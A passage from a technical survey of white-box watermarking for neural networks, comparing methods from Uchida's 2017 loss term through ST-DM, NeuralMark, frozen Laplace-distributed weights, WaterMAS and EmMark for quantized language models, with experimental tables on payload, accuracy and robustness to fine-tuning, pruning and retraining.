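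The mark also survived the modifications that Uchida and colleagues tried in 2017. They embedded 256 bits during initial training, then fine-tuned the network without the watermark term. The embedding loss rose from 0.0005 to 0.0009 when they fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on the same dataset, and from 0.006 to 0.016 when they fine-tuned a Caltech-101 network on CIFAR-10. The extractor still read every bit correctly in both cases. However, later researchers found that retraining on a less similar task can erase marks of this kind.

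When Uchida and colleagues pruned the marked layer, smallest weights first, they found no bit errors until they had removed more than 65% of the weights, and only 2 at 80%. Removing weights at random or largest first damaged the mark more, because weights close to zero add little to any keyed sum. Even at 95%, many of the sigmoid outputs were still close to 1, which could serve as evidence of a mark after the message had become unreliable.

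Nagai and colleagues confirmed that the mark does not survive distillation. When they trained a new network from random weights on the marked network's predictions, the extractor misread 54% of the bits.

### Why editing the finished weights failed

It would be much cheaper to leave the training alone and adjust the weights afterwards, as people do with the pixels of a finished picture. Uchida and colleagues tested this by minimising

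½‖w − w<sub>0</sub>‖² + λE<sub>R</sub>

where w<sub>0</sub> holds the finished averaged weights. The first part is half the squared distance between the new weights and the old ones. It replaces the task loss, so the program needs no pictures at all.

| λ | Half the squared distance moved | Wrong bits | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 53.1% | 8.04% |
| 1 | 0.184 | 32.4% | 8.52% |
| 10 | 1.652 | 0% | 10.57% |
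| 100 | 7.989 | 0% | 13.00% |

At λ = 1, the classifier was already slightly worse and a third of the message was still wrong. The researchers tested no values of λ between 1 and 10, so a readable message might have been possible with an error somewhat below the 10.57% at λ = 10, though probably still above the error from embedding during training.

The method probably failed because distance is a poor substitute for the task loss. A change of a given size adds the same distance whether or not the classifier depends on the weight being changed. Training on the task loss corrects harmful changes and leaves harmless ones in place. In their survey, Li and colleagues also say that direct editing makes it difficult to estimate the watermark's effect on the network's performance. Nagai and colleagues compare the damage to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a second task loses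 its skill at the first, and suggest borrowing methods developed to prevent it.

An owner can also add the watermark directly to the weights, then fine-tune the network to recover lost accuracy. In *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking*, Sangeeth, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) add a small multiple of an erratic but reproducible number sequence to the weights of one layer. They then fine-tune the network on its original data at a tenth of the original learning rate, and report a negligible drop in accuracy. The fine-tuning loss has no watermark term, so it doesn't penalize changes that weaken the watermark. The owner also has to keep the original weights, because the verifier looks for the sequence in the difference between the original and watermarked weights.

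### What λ controls

λ multiplies the watermark's share of every step, so raising it makes the keyed sums move faster relative to the changes that the task requires. It is natural to think of λ as the strength of the watermark, but λ alone does not determine how large the sums become. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González (2020), in *Adam and the Ants*, worked out how far the watermark term moves the weights under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method used in the worked example. In their formula, λ appears only multiplied by the learning rate and the number of steps. As far as the watermark term is concerned, doubling λ has the same effect as training for twice as long.

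A published value of λ means little without the learning rate, the length of training and the scale of the key, as a failed replication seems to illustrate. Nagai and colleagues had embedded 1,024 bits in the layer with 576 averaged weights, with no bit errors and a test error of 8.43%. Li, Tondi and Barni (2020), in *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network*, tried the same message length in the same kind of layer, also with λ = 0.01, but began with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1. The extractor misread 7.3% of the bits, and the test error was 12.11%. They then made the sigmoid ten times steeper, which is equivalent to multiplying every number in the key by ten. The bit errors disappeared, and the test error fell to 8.90%.

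The choice of training method matters even more. Many developers use Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's slope. If the watermark term acted alone, multiplying λ by 100 would multiply both the slope and its typical size by 100, so the steps would stay the same. With the task loss also present, λ still affects which term has more influence on a weight's direction, but it no longer sets the size of the steps.

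This makes the watermark less secret. In the worked example, SGD moved the fourth weight four times as far as the third because its key number was four times as large. With Adam, a first step of size 0.1 would move all four weights by 0.1, up or down according to the sign of the key number. Over many steps, the marked weights split into two groups that move away from zero in opposite directions, which Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González compare to ants on a trail.

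They demonstrated this on FFDNet, a network that removes noise from photographs. After they embedded 256 bits using a random key, λ = 1 and the Adam optimizer, the histogram of the marked layer's weights had two obvious spikes, one on each side of zero. The 2017 finding that a random key leaves the histogram largely unchanged holds for SGD, which Uchida and colleagues used, but not for Adam.

Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González found that it helps to make the columns of numbers for different bits orthogonal, so that changing one keyed sum leaves the others unchanged. They also propose a stronger remedy called block-orthonormal projections. Before each step, the program applies a secret rotation to blocks of the layer's weights and their slopes. Adam takes its step on the rotated numbers, and the program rotates the result back. Adam's uniform steps then become steps of many different sizes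 in the original weights, and the two spikes disappear. The weight distribution changes about as little as it does with SGD.

Even with SGD, however, embedding the watermark increases the variance of the weights. In the formula for orthogonal keys, this increase is proportional to the number of message bits, so a long message can noticeably widen the distribution without changing its shape.

### Spread-transform dither modulation

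With the sign rule, some bits are much harder to embed than others. If a keyed sum starts at −8 and the bit should be 1, training has to move the sum past zero. Li and colleagues avoid this with spread-transform dither modulation (ST-DM), a technique from image watermarking. The spread transform is the keyed sum, which spreads a bit over many weights. Dither modulation is a different rule for reading the bit from that sum.

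In its original form, dither modulation places two sets of marks along the number line. The marks for 0 lie at multiples of a spacing Δ, and the marks for 1 lie halfway between them. To embed a bit, the embedder moves the value to the nearest mark for that bit, which is never more than Δ/2 away. To read the bit, the extractor finds the nearest mark in either set.

Rounding to a mark is a sudden jump, which gives a training program no slope to follow. Li and colleagues therefore replace the sigmoid in the watermark term with a smooth wave:

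θ(s) = e<sup>α sin βs</sup> / (1 + e<sup>α sin βs</sup>)

The bit is 1 wherever sin βs is zero or more. The number β sets the width of the alternating stripes of 0 and 1, and α sets how sharp their edges are. The main experiments set both to 10, which makes each stripe about 0.314 wide. A sum s of −2 lies in a stripe for 0. Training can change the bit to 1 by raising the sum past −1.885, an increase of about 0.115, whereas the sign rule would require an increase of 2.

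The stripes also make more messages possible. Under the sign rule, one weight w with the key rows 1 and −2 could not carry the message 00. With stripes, w = 0.39 gives the sums 0.39 and −0.78, which both decode to 0.

Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with each method, using the steeper sigmoid for the sign rule to make the comparison fair. Their unmarked network had a test error of 8.73%. Each cell in the last two columns gives the test error, then the share of wrong bits.

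| Averaged weights | Message bits | Bits per weight | Sign rule | ST-DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 1,024 | 1.78 | 8.90%; 0% | 7.63%; 0% |
| 576 | 1,200 | 2.08 | 8.05%; 15.7% | 7.96%; 0% |
| 1,152 | 2,048 | 1.78 | 8.93%; 0% | 7.85%; 0% |
| 1,152 | 2,400 | 2.08 | 8.22%; 12.5% | 8.22%; 0% |
| 2,304 | 4,096 | 1.78 | 8.60%; 0% | 7.64%; 0% |
| 2,304 | 4,800 | 2.08 | 8.25%; 11.9% | 8.65%; 0% |
| 4,032 (three layers) | 7,168 | 1.78 | 9.97%; 0% | 8.31%; 0% |
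| 4,032 (three layers) | 8,400 | 2.08 | 9.75%; 13.1% | 8.19%; 0% |

The sign rule works at 1.78 bits per weight and fails at 2.08 in every row, as expected from the limit of two bits per weight in Cover's theorem. ST-DM exceeds that limit without error. The payload gain shown in these networks is only 17%, from 1.78 to 2.08 bits per weight, but Li and colleagues did not find the point at which ST-DM fails, so the true gain may be larger. In two other classifiers, ResNet-50 and ResNet-34, the sign rule already misread about 13% of the bits at roughly 1.75 bits per weight, while ST-DM misread none.

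The improvement in test error is harder to judge. At 1.78 bits per weight, ST-DM networks had test errors 0.96 to 1.66 percentage points lower than networks marked with the sign rule, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. However, Li and colleagues chose β by comparing test errors at 1,024 bits in the smallest layer, so the figure of 7.63% overstates how well the method performs. Most of the marked networks also had lower test errors than the unmarked one. The researchers suggest that the watermark term may reduce overfitting, but an unusually poor training run for the unmarked network would produce the same result.

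Narrow stripes limit the margin for error. A sum in the middle of a stripe is only 0.157 from either edge, whereas under the sign rule the margin can keep growing for as long as training continues. If β is too high, the stripes are too narrow for training to move the sums into the right ones. At β = 30, the extractor misread 48% of the bits, which is hardly better than guessing.

In the robustness tests, though, the difference was small. Both marks survived 20 further rounds of training on CIFAR-10 without errors. When the researchers set randomly chosen weights in the marked layer to zero, ST-DM produced its first bit errors at 70% pruning, while the sign rule still had none. At that level, however, both classifiers were wrong on more than a fifth of the pictures. Retraining on traffic signs made both messages unreadable, a weakness that Tondi and colleagues later addressed by fixing the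 marked weights before training.

### Letting the message choose the weights

The watermark term has changed little since 2017. Yao and colleagues' NeuralMark still multiplies averaged weights by a random key, applies a sigmoid and adds the cross-entropy to the task loss, with λ = 1. NeuralMark differs in where the message comes from and which weights carry it.

NeuralMark derives the message from the owner's key by running the key through SHAKE-256, a hash function that is infeasible to reverse, and taking the first 256 bits of the output. Because the key determines the message, a thief cannot choose a message and then calculate a key that extracts it from the stolen weights. The owner can add a name or customer number to the hash input to give each customer a different message.

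The embedder then uses the message to select weights. It writes the message repeatedly alongside the layer's list of weights, keeps each weight next to a 1, and leaves the rest out of the calculation. It repeats this selection on the shortened list, for four rounds in total in the main image experiments. If about half the message bits are ones, roughly a sixteenth of the weights remain. Finally, it averages neighbouring weights in the remaining list and embeds the message in those averages.

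Yao and colleagues illustrate the purpose with 16 weights. After one round, an owner whose message is 1010 and a thief whose message is 0110 each keep eight weights, four of which are shared. After a second round, each keeps four, and none are shared. A thief who embeds a second watermark in the same way will therefore mostly disturb weights that the owner's watermark doesn't use. More rounds reduce the overlap further but leave fewer weights to average, which makes the watermark slightly less resistant to pruning.

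The filter barely affects classification accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an unmarked ResNet-18 reached 94.76% accuracy, one marked by the 2017 method 94.87%, and one marked by NeuralMark 94.50%. One pass through the training data took 25.2 seconds, compared with 23.6 without a mark. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy was between 75.84% and 76.51% for messages of 64 to 2,048 bits, with no steady decline as the message grew, and the extractor recovered every message without error.

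The mark stays readable in large part because of the averaging at the end. Without it, setting 80% of the marked layer's weights to zero left only 70% of the bits correct, compared with 99% in the full scheme.

Unlike the original method, NeuralMark needs the message to find the weights that carry it, so an owner can check a suspect copy for a particular customer's mark but cannot read out an unknown serial number. An owner with 10,000 customers would have to run the check 10,000 times, which is tedious but takes little computation. Because NeuralMark chooses weights by their position in the list, it also appears to lose the protection against reordered filters that Uchida and colleagues gained by averaging.

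## Fixing the marked weights before training

A watermark term in the training loss gradually changes the marked weights until they carry the message. Tondi and colleagues instead choose the values of the marked weights before training and keep them fixed while the other weights learn the task. Their method follows from an argument about how large a marked weight can be.

### Why secrecy causes the conflict

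A watermark in a picture becomes noticeable if it is too strong, but Tondi and colleagues argue that there is no such direct limit in a network, because its spare weights can usually learn to compensate for a few unusual ones. They add that activation functions, the simple steps that follow each neuron's sum, tend to cap very large values before they reach the output.

Without a limit on their size, a few enormous weights could carry a very long message, but anyone who looked at the weights would spot them. Retraining shifts every weight a little, which will not change the sign of a weight a thousand times larger than the shift. In principle, one large enough weight could hold the whole message in its exact value.

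To hide the watermark, the owner has to keep each marked weight close to the usual size. Weights of that size are easier to disturb, so the owner needs more of them per bit, and training can no longer adjust those weights for the task. Tondi and colleagues conclude that the need for secrecy creates a trade-off between imperceptibility on one side and payload and robustness on the other.

They redraw the trade-off triangle as a tetrahedron standing on its point, with secrecy increasing towards the top. Near the point, where the owner needs little secrecy, the corners for payload, robustness and imperceptibility lie close together, so one watermark can satisfy all three requirements. Each horizontal slice is a triangle, and its corners are further apart higher up.

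The argument seems mostly right, but "unlimited payload" is an exaggeration. A weight stored in 32 bits can never carry more than 32 bits, and the practical limit is much lower because the possible values must be far enough apart to survive retraining. If retraining can shift a weight by 0.1 in either direction, storing ten bits in one weight requires 1,024 values spaced 0.2 apart, a range of about 205. Using one large weight per bit would be more sensible. In a network of ten million weights, a 1,024-bit message would then take up about one weight in 10,000.

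Large weights can also cause problems. ReLU, the usual activation function in image classifiers, turns negative values into zero but leaves positive ones unchanged, so it doesn't limit the large positive values these weights can produce. Normalization layers, which rescale the values inside a network, do more to limit the effect of a huge weight, but the input it multiplies can still outweigh the neuron's other inputs. Quantization adds to the problem because the largest weight in a layer often sets the scale for the rest. If the ordinary weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and one marked weight is 10, the values available in an 8-bit version are about 0.078 apart, which leaves only a few for all the ordinary weights.

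The best evidence for the argument comes from a method that does little to hide the mark. *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks with Greedy Residuals* (Liu, Weng and Zhu, 2021) also uses a watermark term, but the term mainly enlarges the biggest weights in a network's first layer. When Tondi and colleagues marked ResNet-18 with 256 bits in this way, its test error was 5.3%, compared with 5.1% without a mark. The message survived retraining on two new tasks with no wrong bits. But a histogram of the layer's weights had obvious peaks at large values. An attacker could destroy the mark by setting every weight above 0.15 in that layer to zero, then restore the network's performance by retraining for about a quarter of one pass through the data.

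Tondi and colleagues use secrecy mainly to mean that an attacker cannot work out from the weights which ones carry the message. Someone who knows the positions can erase or overwrite the watermark even without being able to read it. Yao and colleagues raise this problem with the 2017 method, where an attacker who identifies the marked weights can train a counterfeit message into them.

### Choosing, freezing and reading the weights

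For a message of l bits and a spreading factor of S, embedding takes five steps:

1. Choose n = S × l weight positions at random, in one or more layers.
2. Generate n random numbers from a suitable distribution. These numbers and the positions form the key.
3. Assign S of the numbers to each message bit. If the bit is 1, keep their signs, and if it is 0, reverse them all.
4. Write the results into the chosen positions and give the other weights random starting values, as usual.
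5. Train the network on its task, but never update the marked weights.

The extractor reads each bit from the sign of a keyed sum, as in the 2017 method, but the sum covers only the S weights assigned to that bit.

Suppose that S is 4, the key numbers for one bit are 0.5, −1.2, 0.3 and −0.1, and the bit is 0. The embedder reverses the signs and fixes the weights at −0.5, 1.2, −0.3 and 0.1. The products of the weights and key numbers sum to −1.79, so the extractor reads a 0. Until someone modifies the network, each sum is the total of the squared key numbers with the sign that matches the bit, so there are no bit errors. If a thief retrains the network and the weights become −0.3, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the third weight has changed sign, but the sum is −1.22 and the extractor still reads a 0.

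Using more weights per bit makes the message more robust because independent shifts partly cancel out. With S weights per bit, the sum grows in proportion to S, while the typical disturbance from random shifts grows only with the square root of S. Doubling the magnitude of the marked weights therefore helps about as much as using four times as many. Choosing their positions at random also helps, because scattered weights are more likely to change independently.

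The main practical drawback is that the owner has to set the message before training starts, so this method cannot mark a finished network. To give three customers different serial numbers, the owner has to train three networks. That is affordable for small image classifiers but not for leading general-purpose models.

*SEAL* applies a similar idea during fine-tuning. It inserts a constant secret matrix between the two small trainable matrices of a LoRA adapter. Training then adapts these two matrices to the secret one, without a watermark term in the loss.

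### Why a Laplace distribution hides the marked weights best

The owner wants marked weights that are large enough to be robust but otherwise resemble the ordinary ones. Tondi and colleagues measure the resemblance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If f is the distribution of the marked weights and g that of the ordinary weights, the divergence is

D(f‖g) = ∫ f(w) ln [f(w) / g(w)] dw

It is zero when the distributions are identical. Otherwise, it measures how much evidence a marked weight gives, on average, that it did not come from the ordinary distribution.

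The weights of a trained network typically cluster around zero, with a few much larger ones on either side. Tondi and colleagues approximate this with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially in both directions:

g(w) = e<sup>−|w|/m</sup> / (2m)

Here m is the average size of an ordinary weight, ignoring its sign. Let γ be the average size that the owner wants for the marked weights. Putting g into the divergence gives

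D(f‖g) = −h(f) + ln(2m) + γ/m

where h(f) = −∫ f(w) ln f(w) dw is the entropy of f, a measure of how spread out and unpredictable the marked weights are. Since m and γ are fixed, the owner can reduce the divergence only by raising the entropy.

The owner should draw the key numbers from a Laplace distribution, because it has the highest entropy for a given average size. By the same calculation, the divergence of f from a Laplace distribution with the same average size γ is −h(f) + ln(2γ) + 1. A divergence is never negative, so h(f) is at most 1 + ln(2γ), and only the Laplace distribution reaches this maximum. The Laplace distribution is also symmetric, so reversing the signs for a 0 does not change the distribution, whatever the message is.

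The strength setting C controls how large the marked weights are. Tondi and colleagues set γ = Cσ/√2, where σ is the standard deviation of the ordinary weights in the layer. For a Laplace distribution, m = σ/√2, so C is the ratio of γ to m. The smallest possible divergence is then C − 1 − ln C, which is zero at C = 1, about 0.09 at C = 1.5 and 0.31 at C = 2.

The theorem adds little at C = 1, because the best way to hide the marked weights is obviously to draw them from the same distribution as the ordinary ones. It is useful when the owner wants larger weights. In either case, the owner needs to know σ before training the marked network, which probably means training an unmarked one first.

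The match was good in two of the three networks where Tondi and colleagues measured it. All three had C = 1, so the divergence should have been close to zero. It was 0.066 in a layer of XceptionNet and 0.082 in a layer of DenseNet-169, but 0.678 in a layer of ResNet-18, well above what doubling the size of the marked weights would cause in theory. The two groups of weights in ResNet-18 had similar variances (0.00043 and 0.00049), so the mismatch was probably in the shape of the distribution. An owner could avoid it by drawing the key numbers from the actual weights of an unmarked network. However, only about 2% of that layer's weights carried the message, so the mismatch would be hard to see in a histogram of the whole layer.

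### What the fixed weights cost

Tondi and colleagues first tested the method on an image-forgery detector, an XceptionNet that distinguishes photographs of real faces from faces generated by StyleGAN2. Without a watermark, the detector's test error was 0.55%. They then retrained each marked detector to tell cats from horses, letting all the weights change, and counted the watermark bits that were wrong.

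| Message bits | S | C | Share of each marked layer that was fixed | Test error | Wrong bits after retraining on cats and horses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 1 | 2% | 0.6% | 43 (16.8%) |
| 256 | 3 | 1 | 6% | 0.4% | 12 (4.7%) |
| 256 | 12 | 1 | 22% | 1.3% | 3 (1.2%) |
| 256 | 12 | 1.5 | 22% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 256 | 18 | 1 | 33% | 0.6% | 2 (0.8%) |
| 256 | 18 | 1 | 25%, 17% | 0.6% | 0 |
| 1,024 | 6 | 1 | 33%, 22% | 1.0% | 24 (2.3%) |
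| 1,024 | 12 | 1 | 66%, 44% | 1.0% | 8 (0.8%) |
| 1,024 | 12 | 1.5 | 66%, 44% | 1.0% | 4 (0.4%) |
| 1,024 | 18 | 1 | 70%, 70%, 50%, 33% | 4.4% | 1 (0.1%) |
| 2,048 | 6 | 1 | 47%, 47%, 33%, 22% | 1.0% | 21 (1.0%) |

With 256 bits, the test error was 1.3% at S = 12 but 0.6% at S = 18, even though a larger S fixes more weights, so much of the difference between these networks is probably due to chance. The jump to 4.4% is too large to be explained by chance. At S = 18, a 1,024-bit message needs 18,432 weights, which filled half or more of three of the four marked layers.

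Fine-tuning reversed even this damage. After ten passes through 70% of the original training data, the network's error had fallen from 4.4% to 0.4%, and the extractor still read all 1,024 bits correctly. An owner could therefore keep the marked weights fixed for most of the training and let them change at the end, though some of the robustness to later changes might be lost.

ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and tolerated much longer messages. In the revised 2025 journal version of their paper, Tondi and colleagues embedded up to 16,384 bits. The results for the forgery detector hardly changed between versions. With S = 400, the message took up about 6.6 million weights, more than half the network. The test error on CIFAR-10 was 4.8%, slightly below the unmarked network's 5.1%. The message filled 69% of some layers, about the same share as in the fullest layers of the damaged forgery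 detector. The share of fixed weights alone is therefore a poor predictor of harm, and a limit found in one architecture may not apply to another.

### Survival on a new task

Retraining on a new task changes the weights more than fine-tuning on the old one. In the forgery detector, fine-tuning caused errors only at S = 1, where the extractor misread 16 of 256 bits. Retraining on cats and horses caused 43 errors at S = 1. At S = 18, it caused two errors with the weights in a single layer and none with the weights divided between two layers. Tondi and colleagues found no significant advantage in using more layers unless the layers were getting too full.

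Larger marked weights helped about as much as the square-root rule predicts. Raising C from 1 to 1.5 should help as much as using 2.25 times as many weights per bit. At S = 12, the increase in C removed all three errors from the 256-bit message and cut the errors in the 1,024-bit message from eight to four.

The retrained detectors misclassified between 5.1% and 8.8% of the cats and horses, compared with a baseline of 3.3%. Tondi and colleagues suggest that the error was higher because training on forgery detection is poor preparation for telling animals apart. That is plausible, but testing whether the watermark contributed would require retraining an unmarked forgery detector in the same way.

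ResNet-18 needed much larger spreading factors than XceptionNet. After 200 passes through CIFAR-100, the extractor misread 24% of a 256-bit message at S = 3, 2.3% at S = 25 and none at S = 50. The weights in ResNet-18's marked layers were roughly a hundred times smaller than those in XceptionNet, and the retraining lasted 20 times as long.

Longer messages also needed more weights per bit. At S = 50, the extractor misread 1 bit of a 1,024-bit message, but with a 16,384-bit message it misread 171 bits even at S = 250. If retraining disturbed all weights equally, the error rate would depend on S, not on message length. The longer message may have left few unmarked weights to adapt to the new task, forcing retraining to change the marked ones more. It also occupied eight layers instead of two, and some of those layers may have changed more than others.

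At S = 400, the 16,384-bit message survived intact, but the network's error on CIFAR-100 was 29.4%, compared with 23.8% for an unmarked network. Most other marked networks were within about 1.5 percentage points of the unmarked one. A very long message may therefore make a network less useful for new tasks even when it does not harm performance on the original one. The gap was smaller after retraining on GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photographs, where the error was 4.1%, compared with 3.6% for the unmarked network.

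### Comparison with the loss-based methods

Tondi and colleagues ran the same tests on three methods that embed the message through the training loss: the original method of Uchida and colleagues, the dither-modulation method of Li, Tondi and Barni (2020), and the large-weight method of Liu and colleagues. The table gives the share of wrong bits in networks first trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Message bits | Before any change | After fine-tuning | After retraining on GTSRB | After retraining on CIFAR-100 |
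|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 128 | 0% | 0% | 51.6% | 43.0% |
| Uchida and colleagues | 256 | 0% | 5.1% | 55.1% | 44.1% |
| Uchida and colleagues | 1,024 | 4.6% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.5% |
| Li and colleagues | 128 | 0% | 28.1% | 47.2% | 50.0% |
| Li and colleagues | 256 | 0% | 23.0% | 50.0% | 50.8% |
| Li and colleagues | 1,024 | 0% | 30.8% | 50.2% | 50.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | 128 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
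| Liu and colleagues | 256 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,024 | 0% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Tondi and colleagues | 128, 256 and 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After retraining on a new task, the first two methods performed at or near chance. Both used DenseNet-169, and their networks also had higher test errors, at 6.6% to 7.1%, than the 4.7% of an unmarked DenseNet-169 in the main experiments.

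The comparison is not entirely even, because the first two methods marked one layer of DenseNet-169, as in the earlier work by Li and colleagues, whereas the fixed-weight results in the table come from ResNet-18. The architecture does not explain the gap, since the fixed-weight method also preserved all 1,024 bits when DenseNet-169 was retrained on GTSRB. The number of marked weights could explain part of it. The 1,024-bit message in ResNet-18 used 76,800 weights in two layers, and a loss-based watermark that used that many weights might also last longer.

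For short messages, Liu and colleagues' method was as robust as fixing the weights, but it could not match the payload. Before anyone changed the network, the extractor misread 4.7% of the bits in a 2,048-bit message and 26% in a 4,096-bit message. Payload therefore remained limited in practice even without secrecy, at least when the message was embedded in a single layer through the training loss.

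Tondi and colleagues also tried deleting the largest weights from their own network, assuming the attacker knew which layers carried the message. To damage the watermark, the attacker had to delete so many weights that repairing the network took as much work as training a new one. They left more sophisticated attacks to future research, including overwriting and finding the marked weights from their effect on the network's performance. The secrecy of the method therefore depends mainly on how closely the distributions match.

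### Making the marked weights costly to change

Tondi and colleagues hide the marked weights because they assume that an attacker who found them could change them without much harm to the network's performance. In the earlier *Delving in the loss landscape to embed robust watermarks into neural networks*, Tartaglione, Grangetto and colleagues (2021) instead train the network so that changing the marked weights ruins its performance. They convert the pixel values of a picture into weights of ordinary size, place them at secret positions and leave them unchanged during training. At each training step, they make R temporary copies of the network and add small random changes to the marked weights in each copy. They then adjust the unmarked weights to lower the loss of the real network and raise the loss of the copies.

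As a result, the marked weights sit at the bottom of a steep valley in the loss. If fine-tuning moves one of them, the loss rises sharply and the next steps tend to push it back. When the researchers fine-tuned a small classifier of handwritten digits, the picture gradually faded with R = 0, which is plain freezing, and lasted longer as R increased. In two larger classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, four copies were enough to keep the recovered picture almost perfectly correlated with the original.

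The fading at R = 0 is compatible with the results of Tondi and colleagues. Tartaglione and colleagues stored each pixel value in a single weight and measured how well the values survived, whereas the method of Tondi and colleagues only needs a sum over dozens of weights to keep its sign.

The extra copies make training slow. De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2024), in *WaterMAS*, replace the random changes with a single calculated one. If u stands for the unmarked weights, v for the marked ones and L for the task loss, each training step first calculates

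v′ = v − ρ ∇<sub>v</sub>L(u, v) / ‖∇<sub>v</sub>L(u, v)‖

The symbol ∇<sub>v</sub>L is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the marked weights. The formula therefore moves the marked weights a short distance ρ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the direction that fine-tuning would take. The program then updates only the unmarked weights:

u ← u − η∇<sub>u</sub>L(u, v) + λ∇<sub>u</sub>L(u, v′)

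The first change, with learning rate η, improves the real network. The second makes the network worse at the shifted position v′, so that moving the marked weights no longer improves it. De Sousa Trias and colleagues set ρ to 0.01 and λ to 0.00001. On ResNet-18, one pass through CIFAR-10 took 19 seconds, compared with 12 without a watermark and 96 with the method of Tartaglione and colleagues.

The watermark in the main tests was a 32 × 32 pixel picture with three colour channels, which occupied 3,072 weights scattered across the network. The owner recovers the picture and compares it with the original by eye or by correlation. De Sousa Trias and colleagues call this a one-bit payload, but it is usually called a zero-bit watermark. By comparison, Tondi and colleagues put a readable 256-bit message into 4,608 weights of the forgery detector. WaterMAS might be able to carry more, but its developers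 did not test this.

They marked four CIFAR-10 classifiers and DeepLabV3, a network that divides street scenes into regions such as road and pavement. For DeepLabV3, the table shows how far the overlap between predicted and true regions falls short of perfect.

| Network | Error without a mark | Error with WaterMAS | After 25 further passes of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 9.6% | 10.6% | 9.6% |
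| ResNet-18 | 15.7% | 13.6% | 11.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 27.1% | 26.3% | 25.4% |
| SwinT | 16.3% | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| DeepLabV3 | 29.5% | 29.9% | 27.2% |

De Sousa Trias and colleagues describe the methods they compared as similarly imperceptible. For WaterMAS, that is fair on four of the networks, but SwinT's error rose by almost five percentage points. SwinT's error also rose by about two points with the method of Tartaglione and colleagues and about five with that of Uchida and colleagues.

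The watermark survived all four attacks: fine-tuning, random noise, pruning of up to 90% of the neurons, and quantization to as few as 2 bits. In the harshest cases, it survived even though the network was no longer useful. After 90% pruning, for example, the CIFAR-10 classifiers were wrong on 78% to 90% of the pictures.

Adding noise with twice the standard deviation of the weights in the attacked layer left ResNet-18's error at 13.6%, which is puzzling because the method should make the network sensitive to small changes. One explanation is that the marked weights were scattered over the whole network, so few were in that layer.

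The fine-tuning tests continued training on the original task. A new task has a different loss, which may not have the same steep valley. Tondi and colleagues say that the earlier method of Tartaglione and colleagues is not robust to retraining on a new task. WaterMAS uses the same kind of protection, so it may well have the same weakness.

De Sousa Trias and colleagues also considered an attacker who has the key and alters only the marked weights. With 3,072 marked weights, this raised the error of VGG16 by only 1.4 percentage points, but that of MobileNetV3 by 10 and that of SwinT by 37. With 12,288 marked weights, the error rose by about 50 points in both MobileNetV3 and SwinT. The same attack on a watermark from the 2017 method changed the error by less than one point. If the owner marks enough weights, removing a WaterMAS watermark can therefore greatly increase the model's error even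 when the attacker has the key. An attacker with suitable training data could probably repair some of the damage by retraining the other weights.

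## Watermarking a language model that is already trained

The methods described so far suit a network that its owner can train to carry a watermark. Few developers of large language models could do that for each customer. A developer could instead add the watermark term to the loss in a later fine-tuning run, but Zhang and Koushanfar (2024) argue in *EmMark* that this kind of training takes too much computation to scale to large models.

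Many developers also publish their weights, and anyone can then fine-tune, quantize or merge them. Merging means averaging the weights of several models that descend from the same base. Averaging a marked model equally with an unmarked relative halves every change the watermark made to the weights. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that earlier schemes are also vulnerable to reordering or rescaling of the weights. If the unmarked weights are already public, subtracting them from the marked ones can expose the watermark, so the owner should embed it before the first release.

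### Writing into quantized weights

Zhang and Koushanfar's method, EmMark, embeds a watermark without any training. It marks a model after quantization, when each weight is a small whole number. The embedder adds one to a chosen weight to write a 1 and subtracts one to write a 0. The extractor recovers the bit by subtracting the original weight from the marked one. For example, if weights of 5 and −4 become 6 and −5, the message bits are 1 and 0.

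Choosing which weights to change is hard because a 4-bit weight has so few possible values that one step is a large change. EmMark scores each weight, favouring large ones, for which a change of one is relatively small. The score also favours weights that multiply large activations, because the model depends heavily on them and an attacker can't alter them freely. EmMark excludes weights already at the minimum or maximum value, shortlists at least 50 candidates per message bit, and picks among them with a secret random seed.

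Zhang and Koushanfar measured the watermark's effect with perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens (words or pieces of words). With 40 bits in each 4-bit layer, perplexity stayed the same or fell very slightly in all nine models tested, which had between 125 million and 70 billion weights. Choosing positions at random, by contrast, raised the perplexity of OPT-2.7B from 14.61 to 27.88. Watermarking a model with 30 billion weights took less than ten minutes and needed no graphics processor.

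The owner has to keep the original quantized weights and the full-precision model's activations to find the marked positions again. Zhang and Koushanfar consider fine-tuning harmless because people usually fine-tune a quantized model by adding an adapter, which leaves the quantized weights unchanged. But a user could convert the weights back to full precision, merge in the adapter and quantize the result, which might change any of the quantized weights.

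*Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* later reported far worse results for EmMark, with a perplexity of 416 in Llama-2-7B, compared with 5.30 without the watermark. However, the marked model still chose the right ending for 65.8% of the passages in HellaSwag, a common-sense test, close to the unmarked model's 66.4%. A model that predicted text so badly would be unlikely to score this well, so the high perplexity may come from how the researchers reimplemented EmMark or measured perplexity.

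*AttestLLM* (2025) describes a way to embed a mark both before and after quantization. Rounded weights have no useful gradient, so the training program estimates which way to move by making a random change to some of the weights, then the opposite change, and comparing the two losses. *Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization* (2023) changes the full-precision weights only in ways that disappear when they are quantized to 8 bits. The full-precision model produces the watermark in its answers, while the 8-bit model behaves normally. This discourages people from using the full-precision version, but the mark can't be used to trace an 8-bit copy.

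### Finding a stable subspace in the hidden states

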